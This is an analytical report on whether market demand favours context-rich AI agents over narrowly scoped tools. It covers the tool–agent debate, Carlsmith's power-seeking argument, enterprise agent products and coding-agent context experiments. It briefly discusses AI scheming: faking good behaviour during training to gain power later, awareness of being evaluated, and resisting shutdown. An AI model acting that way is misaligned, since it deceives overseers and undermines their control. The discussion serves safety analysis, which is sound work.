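# Economic demand for context-rich AI agents over narrowly scoped AI tools

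## Scoped tools, context-rich agents and the claim at issue

Businesses use two broad kinds of AI system for software and office work. A *scoped tool* receives only the inputs, permissions and instructions that one defined task needs. A *context-rich agent* acts over many steps and can draw on a wide range of an organisation's information, such as its code, files, messages and goals. Many writers on AI expect customers to value context-rich agents so much more that competition will drive scoped tools off the market. Whether they are right matters to buyers and sellers of these systems. It also matters for AI safety, because some ideas for keeping AI under control depend on scoped tools staying useful and on sale.

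A company that sells annual subscriptions might want to change its billing module so that a customer who cancels halfway through the year gets half the money back. With a scoped tool, a programmer prepares the task. She finds the function that calculates refunds, writes down the new rule, adds test cases with the right answers, and gives the tool only this material. The tool returns a new version of the function. She reads it, runs the tests and adds it to the module.

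A context-rich agent can start from a much vaguer request, such as "make mid-year cancellations fair". It searches the code and finds that the tax report uses the same refund figure. It learns from the project's history that somebody changed the rounding rule two years ago after an auditor complained, so it leaves the rounding alone. It finds in the company's messages that the sales team promised one large customer different terms. It then edits four files, runs the tests, drafts a note for the support staff and asks a person to approve the change.

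*Task context* is all the information about the work itself, including its inputs, purpose and conventions, and the people it serves. *Repository context* is task context held in a software project's code, tests, history and documentation, such as the tax report and the rounding rule. *Organisational context* is task context spread across a company's records, messages, rules and people, such as the company's goals and the promise to the large customer. The company has to supply some of this context deliberately. Programmers often write a *context file*, a briefing with a name like AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads before it starts work on a repository. An agent needs a *connector*, which is software that lets an AI system read from or act in another program, to reach email or a customer database.

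Much of the difference between the agent and the scoped tool lies in who has to find the relevant information. The programmer could have told the scoped tool about the tax report and the large customer if she had known that they mattered. If she hadn't known, the tax return would have been wrong even though the function was correct. Scoped tools leave finding such information to people or other software, so they need more *handoffs*, in which work and information pass from one AI component or person to another.

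### Why scope matters for safety

An AI can get a refund calculation function right without knowing what kind of machine it is, which company trained it, whether engineers are running a test, or who could switch it off. *Situational awareness* is an AI's knowledge of what it is, whether people are testing it or using it, and who oversees it. (An *overseer* is any person or system that tests, monitors, corrects or can shut down an AI.) If people can divide enough of the world's work into tasks as narrow as this refund calculation, an AI can do that work competently without situational awareness.

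Some safety researchers would much prefer AI systems that lack situational awareness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report on scheming AIs, lists it among the prerequisites for an AI to fake good behaviour during training in order to get power later. A system that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to fake good behaviour for its trainers. Carlsmith uses the term fairly broadly, to include a model's understanding that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the world in general.

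A scoped tool built on a general-purpose model may well have situational awareness that its task doesn't require. Scoping limits the information a system receives about a job, but it doesn't remove what the underlying model learned from internet text, much of which is about AI. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being evaluated in 54–80% of cases. The most modest version of the claim is that developers *could* build competent systems without situational awareness if they had reason to.

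The common reply is that labs have every reason not to build scoped tools, because nobody would buy them. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says briefly that labs are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. This is hard to dispute as a description of what the labs are doing. Whether it also rules out scoped tools is a separate question, and people were arguing over a version of it long before there was anything to sell.

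### The tool AI debate

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making a future superhuman AI safe. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute seemed to assume any such AI would be an agent and hardly tried to justify the assumption.

His alternative was something like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a human, including A's likely results and the other good options, while an agent executes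 A. Programmers can separate the calculating from the executing in nearly all modern software, and Karnofsky thought the same would probably be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. He argued that a tool ought to be "our default picture" of how AGI would work.

Karnofsky's distinction differs slightly from the one between scoped tools and context-rich agents, because his depends on whether the system acts. Someone could load every document in a company into data set D, and the system would still be a tool in his sense as long as it only reported back. A program that books meeting rooms is an agent by his definition, even if it is very narrowly scoped and has access only to the room calendar. Acting and having broad access do tend to go together, since an AI that has to complete a whole job encounters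 more of the company. But evidence that customers want AI to act is weaker evidence that they want it to have access to everything.

Karnofsky did consider some of the pressures on his proposal. He answered the worry that a tool would have to collect data by saying that it could explain what further data it needed and why, and that people could drop steps of human review once those steps had proved unnecessary. This is sensible advice, but a company that followed it might end up with an agent without ever deciding to have one. When others told him that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals, he replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This answer fits a reckless programmer better than it fits the company with the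 refund problem, which isn't seeking power over anyone and only wants to stop paying a programmer to gather files.

The writer Gwern Branwen pressed the economic point. As *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum post, sums up his reply, AIs that only compute and leave the rest to humans will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than more autonomous ones. There are two arguments in there. One concerns customers, who pay for results and regard advice as a poor substitute. The other concerns the quality of the thinking: a system that can choose what to look up or try next should reach better answers than one that has to work with whatever somebody gave it. (The post *Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument, that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend turning itself into an agent, which has nothing to do with what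 anybody will pay for.)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) quotes a passage in which Gwern uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. Gwern argues that people really want to be at their destination without driving at all, rather than to get good advice about which way to drive. He allows that regulation, odd cases and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

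The self-driving car is a good example of demand for an agent, but a quite narrow agent is enough. It needs information about roads, other traffic and the passenger's destination, but not the passenger's email. The example is therefore weaker evidence of demand for context-rich agents than it seems.

Gwern later cited military drones as evidence for his view. By his account, promises that humans would always authorise a drone's actions had lasted less than a decade. But armies can lose lives to an enemy that acts faster, and it is hard to know how much of that pressure applies to the market for office software.

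The computer scientist Boaz Barak, responding to Gwern's essay after the arrival of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, thought it was wrong to frame the question as a contest between tools and agents. He accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not claim that an economy restricted to tools would get the same benefits. His point was about specialisation. Training a model to predict a fixed body of text turns computing power into intelligence very efficiently, because the model can take an enormous number of learning steps without having to act and wait for a reward. So Barak pictured an AI product as an "intelligence forklift", a large predictor that uses about 99.9% of the training compute, plus a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot or a stock trader.

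That figure belongs to the GPT-3.5 generation, and developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since. Even then, one could object that if a light adapter can turn a predictor into an agent, and agents sell better, developers will soon make that change. Still, developers can choose a product's intelligence and its scope separately. One underlying model can power a context-rich agent for one customer and a scoped tool for another, so a firm that wants to sell scoped tools doesn't have to develop a second, weaker kind of AI.

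In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason experts seemed unworried about AI risk, but had changed his mind after getting to know the field better.

### Carlsmith on incentives

Carlsmith's 2021 report is about whether AI systems might seek power over people, so he uses two properties that are more exact than "agent". A system does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to plan how to reach its objectives, and then acts on the plan. It has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses in planning are broad and accurate enough to show the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the system should be able to predict about as well as a person what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to keep people from switching it off.

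AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too. A language model that could write an excellent essay on the uses of power would still not qualify unless it used that understanding in making its own plans. This condition separates strategic awareness from situational awareness, since an AI may recognise that it is being tested and not use that knowledge.

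One premise of his argument is that, if it becomes feasible by 2070 to build highly capable systems with both properties, there will be strong incentives to do so. He gives three reasons and puts the most weight on the first, usefulness. Creating and selling a product, running a research programme and winning an election all seem to require someone who understands the situation and can choose actions accordingly, as do many of the smaller tasks involved. Second, even where a task doesn't require strategic awareness, the most efficient way to automate it with the available techniques may be to train a general system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it. Third, these properties might appear as a by-product of sophistication, even if developers didn't intend or notice them.

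Carlsmith uses "incentive" in an unusually wide sense. In his example, if people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. By this standard, there can be strong incentives to build strategically aware AI even if no customer wants it. Only the argument from usefulness bears directly on what people want to buy.

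Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Many tasks, such as translating text or classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and perhaps most valuable tasks won't either. He thinks claims of the form "humans use Y to do X, so an AI will need Y as well" have a poor record, and gives the example of driving, which one might have expected to require a lot of big-picture understanding. Developers might also avoid building systems with planning and strategic awareness because of the danger, though he doesn't expect all of them to be equally careful.

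He uses the iPhone to argue both for and against specialisation. Its camera and flashlight are worse than the best cameras and flashlights, because a device built for one purpose can devote everything to that purpose. Yet people carry the iPhone because they don't want to carry five devices. Similarly, a single personal assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel, and a general system copes better when the task changes. But specialised systems should be less capable overall and so easier to keep safe. An AI that is good at one kind of research and hopeless at hacking could be about as useful for curing cancer as a general one.

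Carlsmith gives the example of an automated chief executive built from several systems. One generates business plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for others. Together they pursue the company's long-term earnings, though no single system does, and Carlsmith counts the combination as an agentic planner with strategic awareness. A modular design does let a human do one of the steps and act as a check, but he expects pressure to remove the slow human as the other steps speed up.

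Carlsmith put the incentives premise at 80%, given feasibility. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, later gave it 90%. Someone could accept either estimate and still expect demand for scoped tools in 2070. Carlsmith's other 20% covers worlds in which systems without these properties are, in his phrase, "basically the only game in town", and in the 80% he still expects such systems to play a key role in the economy.

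### Four claims in one

The statement that "nobody will buy scoped tools" combines four claims that could be true or false separately: context adds value; getting this value takes one integrated system; competition will therefore remove scoped products; and the context customers demand brings situational awareness with it. The economic argument works against the safety idea only if all four are true. People often present evidence for one claim as evidence for all of them.

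The claim that context adds value is the easiest to test. Researchers can run an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. For example, they can give the same model the same billing job with and without the project's history and compare the results. Context may not help, since irrelevant files cost money to process and may distract the model. Even a big gain from ten well-chosen pages would not justify giving the model access to ten thousand.

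Even if the information helps, the company might still get the benefit from several scoped tools, one of which looks up contracts and passes the large customer's terms to another that writes code. Eric Drexler has proposed building broad AI services out of narrow parts in this way. Whether that is good enough depends on how much information is lost in the handoffs. A fair test of this gives both designs access to the same information and changes only how they divide it up. Comparing an agent that has all the information with a tool that has none would not measure the loss. Carlsmith's automated executive illustrates the risk that a suite of narrow systems could cost less and do better work, yet collectively behave like the kind of system its designers were trying to avoid.

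Even if context-rich agents are the better product, that doesn't establish the claim about competition. Scoped tools may be cheaper, easier to check, or the only option a bank's security department will approve, and they can lose most of the market while keeping the jobs where those advantages matter. Safety probably depends on whether someone who wants a scoped tool for a sensitive job can still get a good one without paying a ruinous premium, rather than on market share itself. Sales figures for agents don't settle that, because a customer who buys a context-rich agent may keep using a dozen scoped tools as well.

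People tend to assume the remaining step, from context to situational awareness, rather than argue for it. The billing job required refund rules, a tax report and a promise to a customer, and an AI couldn't learn from these who monitors it or how to shut it down. But companies don't file the two kinds of information separately, and the message archive that holds the sales team's promise may also hold a discussion about which of the AI's changes a human should review. Carlsmith adds that a sophisticated system might infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it. And if the underlying model already learned a good deal about its situation in training, withholding company files can at most keep back local details, such as who reviews the AI's work at this company and when.

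## How an AI system is given context, and how products limit it

A language model has no standing access to a company's files. It answers from what it learned in training and the text it is given. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls that text the model's *context* and defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model receives when it generates a response. The tax report and the promise to the large customer can influence a new refund rule only if they are part of that text, and there are several ways to include them.

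### How information gets in

The simplest way to give a model context is the prompt. A person types or pastes in what the model needs, as the programmer does for the scoped tool. This takes time, and it fails when she leaves out something she didn't know was important, but she also keeps irrelevant material out. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, points out that an agent working through 20 to 50 steps has no such filter, so its context fills up with tool logs, intermediate results and facts that are no longer true. For example, a long reply from a bank's software can stay there through every later step, even when those steps don't need it.

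People can also write instructions once and have software add them to every prompt, which is roughly how context files work. This saves repetition, but somebody still has to know what to write.

Retrieval from an index spares people some of that work. Glean, a company that sells search and AI assistants for business data, copies documents, messages and support tickets from other programs into a searchable index, along with a record of who may open each one. When an employee asks about the travel expense policy, the system looks up relevant passages, leaves out anything the employee isn't allowed to see, and gives the rest to the model. The model then writes an answer, usually with links to the originals. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

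An index is fast, but it takes continual maintenance. Glean warns that a company building its own must keep copying every source's access rules into it, and will leak documents if it gets this wrong. Glean has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells an index, but the problem is real. An index can also be out of date. Glean's *Connector refresh rates* lists default schedules for checking for changes: every two minutes for support cases in the sales program Salesforce, every three hours for Google Drive and every 28 days for an ordinary website. Some programs send an alert when something changes, which shortens the wait. Permission changes can lag too, so the index may still treat a folder as open to someone for a while after a manager removes their access.

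Some material is only partly indexed. Glean doesn't download the contents of files larger than 64 MB, so a search can find them by title or owner, but the model can't use what's in them. Even a complete, current index only helps if the search returns the right passages. A search for "refund policy" might well miss an auditor's complaint about rounding.

An hour-old copy of someone's email or calendar may be useless, so Glean can query the original program at the time of the request. This gives fresher results but makes the answer depend on that program. Glean's *Key terms* explains that the program may slow down or reject requests when there are too many.

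An agent can also find its own context by looking something up, reading the result and deciding what to look for next. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes a "just in time" approach, in which the agent keeps only lightweight references to the data and loads an item when it needs it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works this way. The approach suits vague requests because nobody has to know in advance which files matter.

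*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) gives examples from inside the company. Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for Slack, a program where colleagues exchange messages in shared channels. Steph Soderborg, who works on product strategy, wanted to find every sales representative who had asked for an upcoming feature on a customer's behalf. Claude tried about 20 versions of the search and after 26 minutes returned roughly 24 customer accounts, each with a link to the original request. In another case, Claude flagged three statements while checking a newsletter for the legal team, then settled one itself a few minutes later after finding the answer in internal documents. A scoped tool with access only to the newsletter would have left all three for a person to settle.

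Searching takes time and tokens at every step, and the agent may stop too early. Soderborg also asked for every product problem that large customers had reported in the previous week. After about 50 minutes, Claude posted 37 issues, 23 of them still open. It found 15 more only after she asked it to check its work, so the first pass had missed at least 29% of the issues. In a third case, a marketer asked Claude to turn a Slack discussion into a document for customers, then noticed that Claude had seen only part of the discussion and that this had skewed the draft. Anthropic says Claude sees only a window of the messages when someone tags it partway through a thread, and advises people to restate anything critical.

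Both indexes and agents rely on connectors to reach other programs. Each connector takes an administrator time to set up and needs an account with the right permissions. When a connector is missing, an agent may have to use second-hand information. During Soderborg's first search, Claude was blocked from the company's product-feedback hub, so it gathered what it could from mentions of the hub's items in Slack. A connector that lets an agent read a customer's record may also let it change that record.

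Finally, an agent can keep notes between sessions. They save people from explaining the same thing every week, but they become outdated. Anthropic tells Claude Tag users to prune them, because an entry from a few weeks ago may describe an owner or a convention that is no longer current. It also tells them to keep entries short, since long ones crowd out the rest. A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong prompt, because the agent will keep reading it until somebody notices.

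### One request through Claude Tag

Anthropic launched Claude Tag for business customers on 23 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), an administrator first decides which tools and information Claude may use in which channels. The administrator can set these permissions for all of a company's Slack workspaces, for one workspace or for a single channel. According to *Configure per-channel access*, each channel inherits the permissions set at the wider levels and adds its own, so an engineering channel might get the company's standard connectors plus access to its code.

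In an illustrative thread from Anthropic's documentation, Jordan tags Claude at 9:02 in a product launch channel and asks what is still open. Claude starts a session in a *sandbox*, a temporary, isolated computer where it can run code and handle files. It posts a checklist and works through it, reading 14 open threads, comparing them with the launch plan in Google Drive and noting who needs to act on each unfinished item. At 9:06 a colleague, Sam, replies in the thread asking it to include last week's supplier quotes. He doesn't have to tag Claude again or repeat the original request. Two minutes later Claude reports that eight items are closed and three are open. The oldest open item is a venue contract that the legal team has had since the 2nd.

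Jordan supplied one sentence of context, and Claude found nearly everything else by searching Slack and using the channel's Google Drive connector. According to Anthropic, when Claude needs an outside system such as a data warehouse, the request leaves the sandbox through software called Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against the administrator's rules. If the rules allow it, the proxy attaches the necessary credential and sends the request on, so Claude gets the data without ever handling the credential. If no rule allows the destination, the proxy blocks the request and Claude names the blocked site in the thread.

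A permission checker, which runs on the model Claude Sonnet 5, reviews each action before Claude takes it and can block it. Anthropic lets administrators pre-approve particular actions in a plain sentence, for example that deploying software to a test cluster from this channel is normal.

A few minutes after Claude finishes, its sandbox disappears, but the thread and a transcript of the session remain. If someone replies the next day, Claude gets a new sandbox and carries on. It may also have saved a note about a decision the team made, and it will read that note in later sessions in that channel. Jordan could ask for the same summary every Monday, and Claude would produce it without anyone tagging it.

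Anthropic reports that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, reports that Claude Tag was approving and incorporating 65% of the code changes the team submitted, based on an interview with Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic. It isn't clear whether the figure refers to code that Claude Tag wrote or changes that it approved.

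Either way, the 65% figure doesn't isolate the value of context. Claude Tag's sandbox runs the same engine as the web version of Claude Code, so a programmer who pasted a well-described task into Claude Code might have got equally good results for much of that 65%. People may tag Claude mainly because they already have Slack open. The team also works for the company that makes the product, and uses a version customers can't buy. The figure comes with no test of how Claude Tag performs without the channel's history, notes or connectors.

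### When nobody asks

Claude Tag can also volunteer information, which Anthropic calls "ambient" behaviour. It can flag something relevant from another channel or follow up on a task with no recent activity. People choose how forward Claude should be in each channel. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* suggests starting with an agent that replies only when tagged. People can change this in plain words, such as by telling it to answer any question it can.

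At first, a small classifier looked at each new message on its own and decided whether Claude should speak up. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes a case this missed, in which one engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts evidence that bears on it. Neither asks for help, so the classifier does nothing. Since August 2026, Claude itself has read the messages together, along with its notes and standing instructions, so it can see that the theory needs checking against the evidence and start a thread to do that. It can also give a short answer, add the message to work already under way, or say nothing, which is the right choice for most messages.

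Anthropic says this made Claude "roughly 30% better" at judging when to respond unprompted. The example is convincing, and I expect the extra context helps, but the number can't show how much because Anthropic also replaced a lightweight classifier with a far more capable model when it added the context. The announcement doesn't say what Anthropic measured to get the 30%. It does say that holding more context increases Claude Tag's usage, although Anthropic was not charging customers for the increase at the time.

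### Broad and scoped at once

Anthropic encourages customers to give Claude generous access. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) says the product's value "compounds" as it gains tools and context, because Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document, a support ticket and a database query in one answer. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for it. Anthropic also says the teams that get the most out of Claude are those that grant generous access from the start. Those teams may have got more out of it because they had more work that suited an agent, or more enthusiasm for using one.

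Claude Tag gives each private channel its own Claude identity, with its own access and notes. The Claude in a legal channel can't open code unless someone has given that channel access, and the Claude in an engineering channel can't read the legal team's documents. What Claude learns in a private channel stays there. An administrator can therefore build something close to a scoped tool by putting Claude in a private channel with one connector and a short set of instructions.

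Information from public channels spreads more easily. Claude can save notes from any public channel and then read them in every channel in the workspace, including private ones. It can also search public channels it hasn't joined. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, customers could not turn this search off, and Claude did not work in channels shared with another company. According to Anthropic's later documentation, administrators can limit the search to channels Claude has joined and can turn Claude on in channels shared with other companies.

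Claude's access depends on the channel, so someone without permission to open a code repository can still have Claude read it if the channel has access. Anthropic admits that this is unusual. An administrator who connects a sensitive database to a public channel in effect gives access to everyone who can join. Anthropic plans to also check the permissions of the person asking, for companies that need this.

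No setting can give Claude information that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* notes that Claude in a channel can't see anything people only say aloud or keep to direct messages, and encourages teams to work in public. If the sales team made its promise to the large customer over lunch, the agent would be no better informed than the programmer with her scoped tool.

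### Four separate choices

The agent in the billing example has more information, freedom to act, time and permissions than the other system. Claude Tag controls each of these separately. Channels and connectors determine how much information it has. Permissions determine what it may do in a connected system, so the same data warehouse can be read-only in a general channel and open to changes in the data team's private channel. Its freedom to act depends on whether it waits for a tag and which actions an administrator has approved in advance. Its tasks can range in length from one quick reply to work that runs every week.

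Some useful combinations fit neither of the two standard types. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to check an alerts channel every six hours and post one line about each item. That agent could run for years without anyone prompting it, but it needs to read only one channel. By contrast, a tool in Karnofsky's sense could have a company's whole archive as its data set, answer one question and stop.

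The choices affect one another. An agent that runs for months and keeps notes will accumulate information even if its permissions never change.

### Glean, Work IQ and business suites

Glean draws the boundaries differently. Its index can cover documents, comments, attachments, tickets and code, as well as who belongs to which team and who has edited or viewed what. It uses these to build a graph of how people, documents and projects relate. Glean limits context mainly by who is asking. It copies the access rules from each source, so two employees who ask the same question may get different answers. GitLab, a software company, tells its staff in its *Glean End User Guide* that Glean gives nobody new access and follows each source's rules on how long to keep data.

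Glean's agents can also update a ticket or send a message if an administrator turns on the relevant tools, and the administrator can require a person to approve each use. A company could therefore start with a very broad system that only answers questions, then add permissions to act one at a time.

Microsoft's Work IQ supplies context to Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and to agents that customers build themselves. Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* says Work IQ continuously processes email, calendars, meetings, chats and files, along with patterns of collaboration. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, adds that it learns what skills people have, which projects matter and who works for whom. Copilot's memory includes things users tell it to remember and things it infers from their past chats. Together, this context covers how an organisation works as well as what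 its documents contain.

According to Microsoft's *Work IQ overview*, Work IQ also runs every request on behalf of a particular user and gives it access only to what that user may see. The system checks each request against a set of rules and logs every use of a tool. Customers' data stays within their own Microsoft 365 environment.

Microsoft has also tried to reduce the amount of context an agent has to process. An agent with a separate tool for every operation in email, calendars and files needs hundreds of tool descriptions in its context. Work IQ replaces these tools with ten general ones, such as "fetch" and "create", and lets the agent look up the details when it needs them. Other models inside Work IQ select and package the relevant information, so the customer's agent has less to read. However, the agent might never see an unusual detail that those models left out.

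Patton claims that Work IQ makes Copilot faster, more accurate and more secure than products from AI companies that rely on "connectors alone". He offers no test that holds the model and the documents constant, so a better answer might come from a better model or from access to more files.

Business software vendors are also building agents into the programs they already sell. TechTarget's *Inside the push to turn AI agents into suite functionality* compares four vendors. Salesforce includes ready-made agents in its packages for smaller businesses, mainly for busywork. Oracle has introduced 22 agent applications tied to business objectives and expects customers to reduce human involvement in stages. Workday's agents draw on personnel and financial records and work within its software's existing permissions and approval procedures. Zoom wants to turn meetings into finished work.

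Agents built into a supplier's software start with a lot of context about one part of a company. An agent in a finance suite might already have access to the refund, the customer's account and the rule about who must approve the payment, without anyone building an index. But it would need a connector to see the billing code or the sales team's messages. According to TechTarget, suppliers talk about openness but compete mostly on how well their agents work inside their own products, which is a problem for the many companies that use software from several suppliers.

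The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* calls Claude Tag's approach narrower than Microsoft's or Glean's because it puts the agent in team chat instead of building a layer across every business program. That fairly describes where people use the agent. With enough connectors, though, an agent in one Slack channel can read the code, data warehouse and customer records, while a Copilot user with few permissions may have access to very little.

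## Testing what repository knowledge adds to coding agents

Software is well suited to ablations because researchers can take a change that programmers made to a real project, ask an agent to make it again, and run tests on the result. They can do this for a hundred past changes, with and without giving the agent the project's history, and count how many attempts pass.

Comparing an agent that has the repository's history with one that doesn't shows what the history adds only if nothing else changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what tends to change along with the context: the model, the instructions, the choice of tasks, the token budget and the scoring. If the agent with the history also gets a longer prompt and a second attempt, any improvement could come from any of the three. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task in one attempt will, on average,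 solve three-quarters of them with two independent attempts. Jarmak therefore wants every comparison to report cost alongside success, since a system that spends more has often had more attempts.

The agent also has to use the tool being tested. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent took 41 turns without calling the search tool the task was meant to evaluate. Both versions of the agent had effectively received the same treatment, so the task could not show what the tool added.

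Agents' scores also vary by chance. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, so a two-point gain from one run of each version is hard to distinguish from noise. Testing many tasks from the same project doesn't solve the problem, because projects differ so much. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' proposed changes stay open comes from differences between repositories. This measures waiting time, not correctness, but it is a good reason to distrust a result from three projects.

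### Access and briefings

In most recent experiments on context for coding agents, every agent can open any file in the repository, and the only difference is whether it also receives a context file that describes the project. If agents do equally good work with and without the context file, the file wasn't much use, but access to the repository may still have been indispensable, because the experiments don't vary it.

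More than 60,000 open-source repositories include a context file for coding agents. Companies that sell these agents recommend including one, and several agents have a command that writes it automatically.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files work. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of real problems that users reported in 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had a developer-written context file, so the researchers could test only machine-written ones on them. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 less famous projects whose developers had written one, and compared agents given no file, a machine-written file or the developers' own. They ran four agents once on each task in each condition, for roughly 4,000 runs in total. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's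 Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model.

Machine-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the others, but neither change is statistically significant. The files also raised the cost of an attempt by 20% and 23%, respectively, and those increases are much too consistent to be chance. With the developers' files, the success rate was 2.4 points higher than with no file, though chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time (p = 0.21). The developers' files also beat the machine-written ones (p = 0.038), but this is one of four such comparisons in the paper, so I consider the result only suggestive.

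On the new tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.15 per attempt without a context file and $1.30 with the developers' file, a difference of $150 over 1,000 tasks. If the file also raised the success rate by 2.4 points, the agent would solve 24 more of those tasks. Each extra solved task would then cost $6.25, which is very little compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time.

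That figure needs some care because it combines Claude Code's costs with an average improvement across four agents. Claude Code was the only one of the four that didn't do better with the developers' files, so its extra 15 cents bought no additional solved tasks. Across all four agents, the average cost rises from 46 cents to about 54.5 cents per attempt, which works out to roughly $3.50 per additional solved task. But the 2.4-point improvement may really be zero, in which case the files add cost without helping agents solve more tasks. Neither figure includes the time developers spent writing the files.

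### Why the briefings helped so little

The agents didn't ignore the context files, which rules that out as an explanation for the result. They used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and less than once in a hundred tasks when it didn't.

Many of the files were meant mainly to give the agent an overview of the project, but they did this badly. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real solution had changed, and the overviews made no meaningful difference. This isn't very surprising, since an agent that can list the folders and search the code doesn't need a description of them. GPT-5.1 mini got slower. It ran several commands to find and read the context file, sometimes reading it more than once, although the text was already in its prompt.

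Most of the extra cost came from more thorough work. Agents with context files ran more tests, searched more and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with a developer-written context file than without one. Some of that work may have been useful in ways the experiment couldn't detect, because an attempt counted as a success if it passed the tests. Context files often include instructions to follow a certain style or write documentation, and a project's maintainers may reject working code that lacks them.

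Two features of the design also made it harder for context to help. The researchers removed each new project's version history so that agents couldn't look up the answer, but this also meant no agent could discover something like the auditor's complaint about rounding. And because many of the original requests were too vague to grade fairly, the researchers had an AI that could see the real solution rewrite them. The new versions averaged about 210 words and described the expected behaviour precisely. An agent with such a description needs much less context than one told to "make mid-year cancellations fair".

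### Other studies of supplied knowledge

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July 2026 with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, all from three Python projects. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in their prompt, or with a project wiki they could choose to consult. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, for a total of 288 graded runs. For two of the three projects, the wiki was about 10 and 18 times as long as the context file. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex's pass rate instead fell slightly, from 58.8% with no file to 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki.

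Khatri puts the effect at under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex, but Khatri's own simulation suggests that an experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The agents either always passed or always failed most of the tasks, regardless of the context they were given, so context could have made a difference on only a handful. The result agrees with the larger experiment but adds little evidence.

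Khatri examined the near misses, in which the agent's code failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one case, the task was to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. The agent may equally have lacked a fact about what the maintainers wanted, which one of them could have supplied in a sentence. Khatri reran this task and another near miss with the real context files, and the files never turned a failure into a pass. So the files didn't contain that sentence, but the agent may still have needed it.

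Open-source Python projects may be a poor guide to coding work inside a company. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 43 real development tasks from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. These tasks were much larger, with a median of 1,465 changed lines across 15 files. Agents were scored from 0 to 100 on how much of each written request they fulfilled. Relevant knowledge about the repository was available for 28 of the tasks. Without it, the model Qwen3.7-Max scored 58.5. Pointers to the right places in the code lowered the score by 0.7 points, knowledge matched to the task raised it by 0.7, and a long set of general engineering documents lowered it by 1.5.

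All of these changes are about the size of the noise. When Liu and colleagues ran the same model three times on all 43 tasks without changing anything, its average score ranged from 65.4 to 66.7. They could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points. They conclude only that these fixed bundles of knowledge brought no consistent gain.

The engineers also tried changing when the agent receives the knowledge. An earlier version of Alibaba's coding system gave the agent everything at once. A later version supplied information about the business area, the module and the programming interfaces at the stage where each was relevant, without increasing the total amount. Over three releases, the average score with one model rose from 59.4 to 63.0, a bigger improvement than any of the fixed bundles produced. The timing may have contributed, but the engineers also changed the agent's planning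 and its guidance on using tools, so the gain can't be attributed to timing alone.

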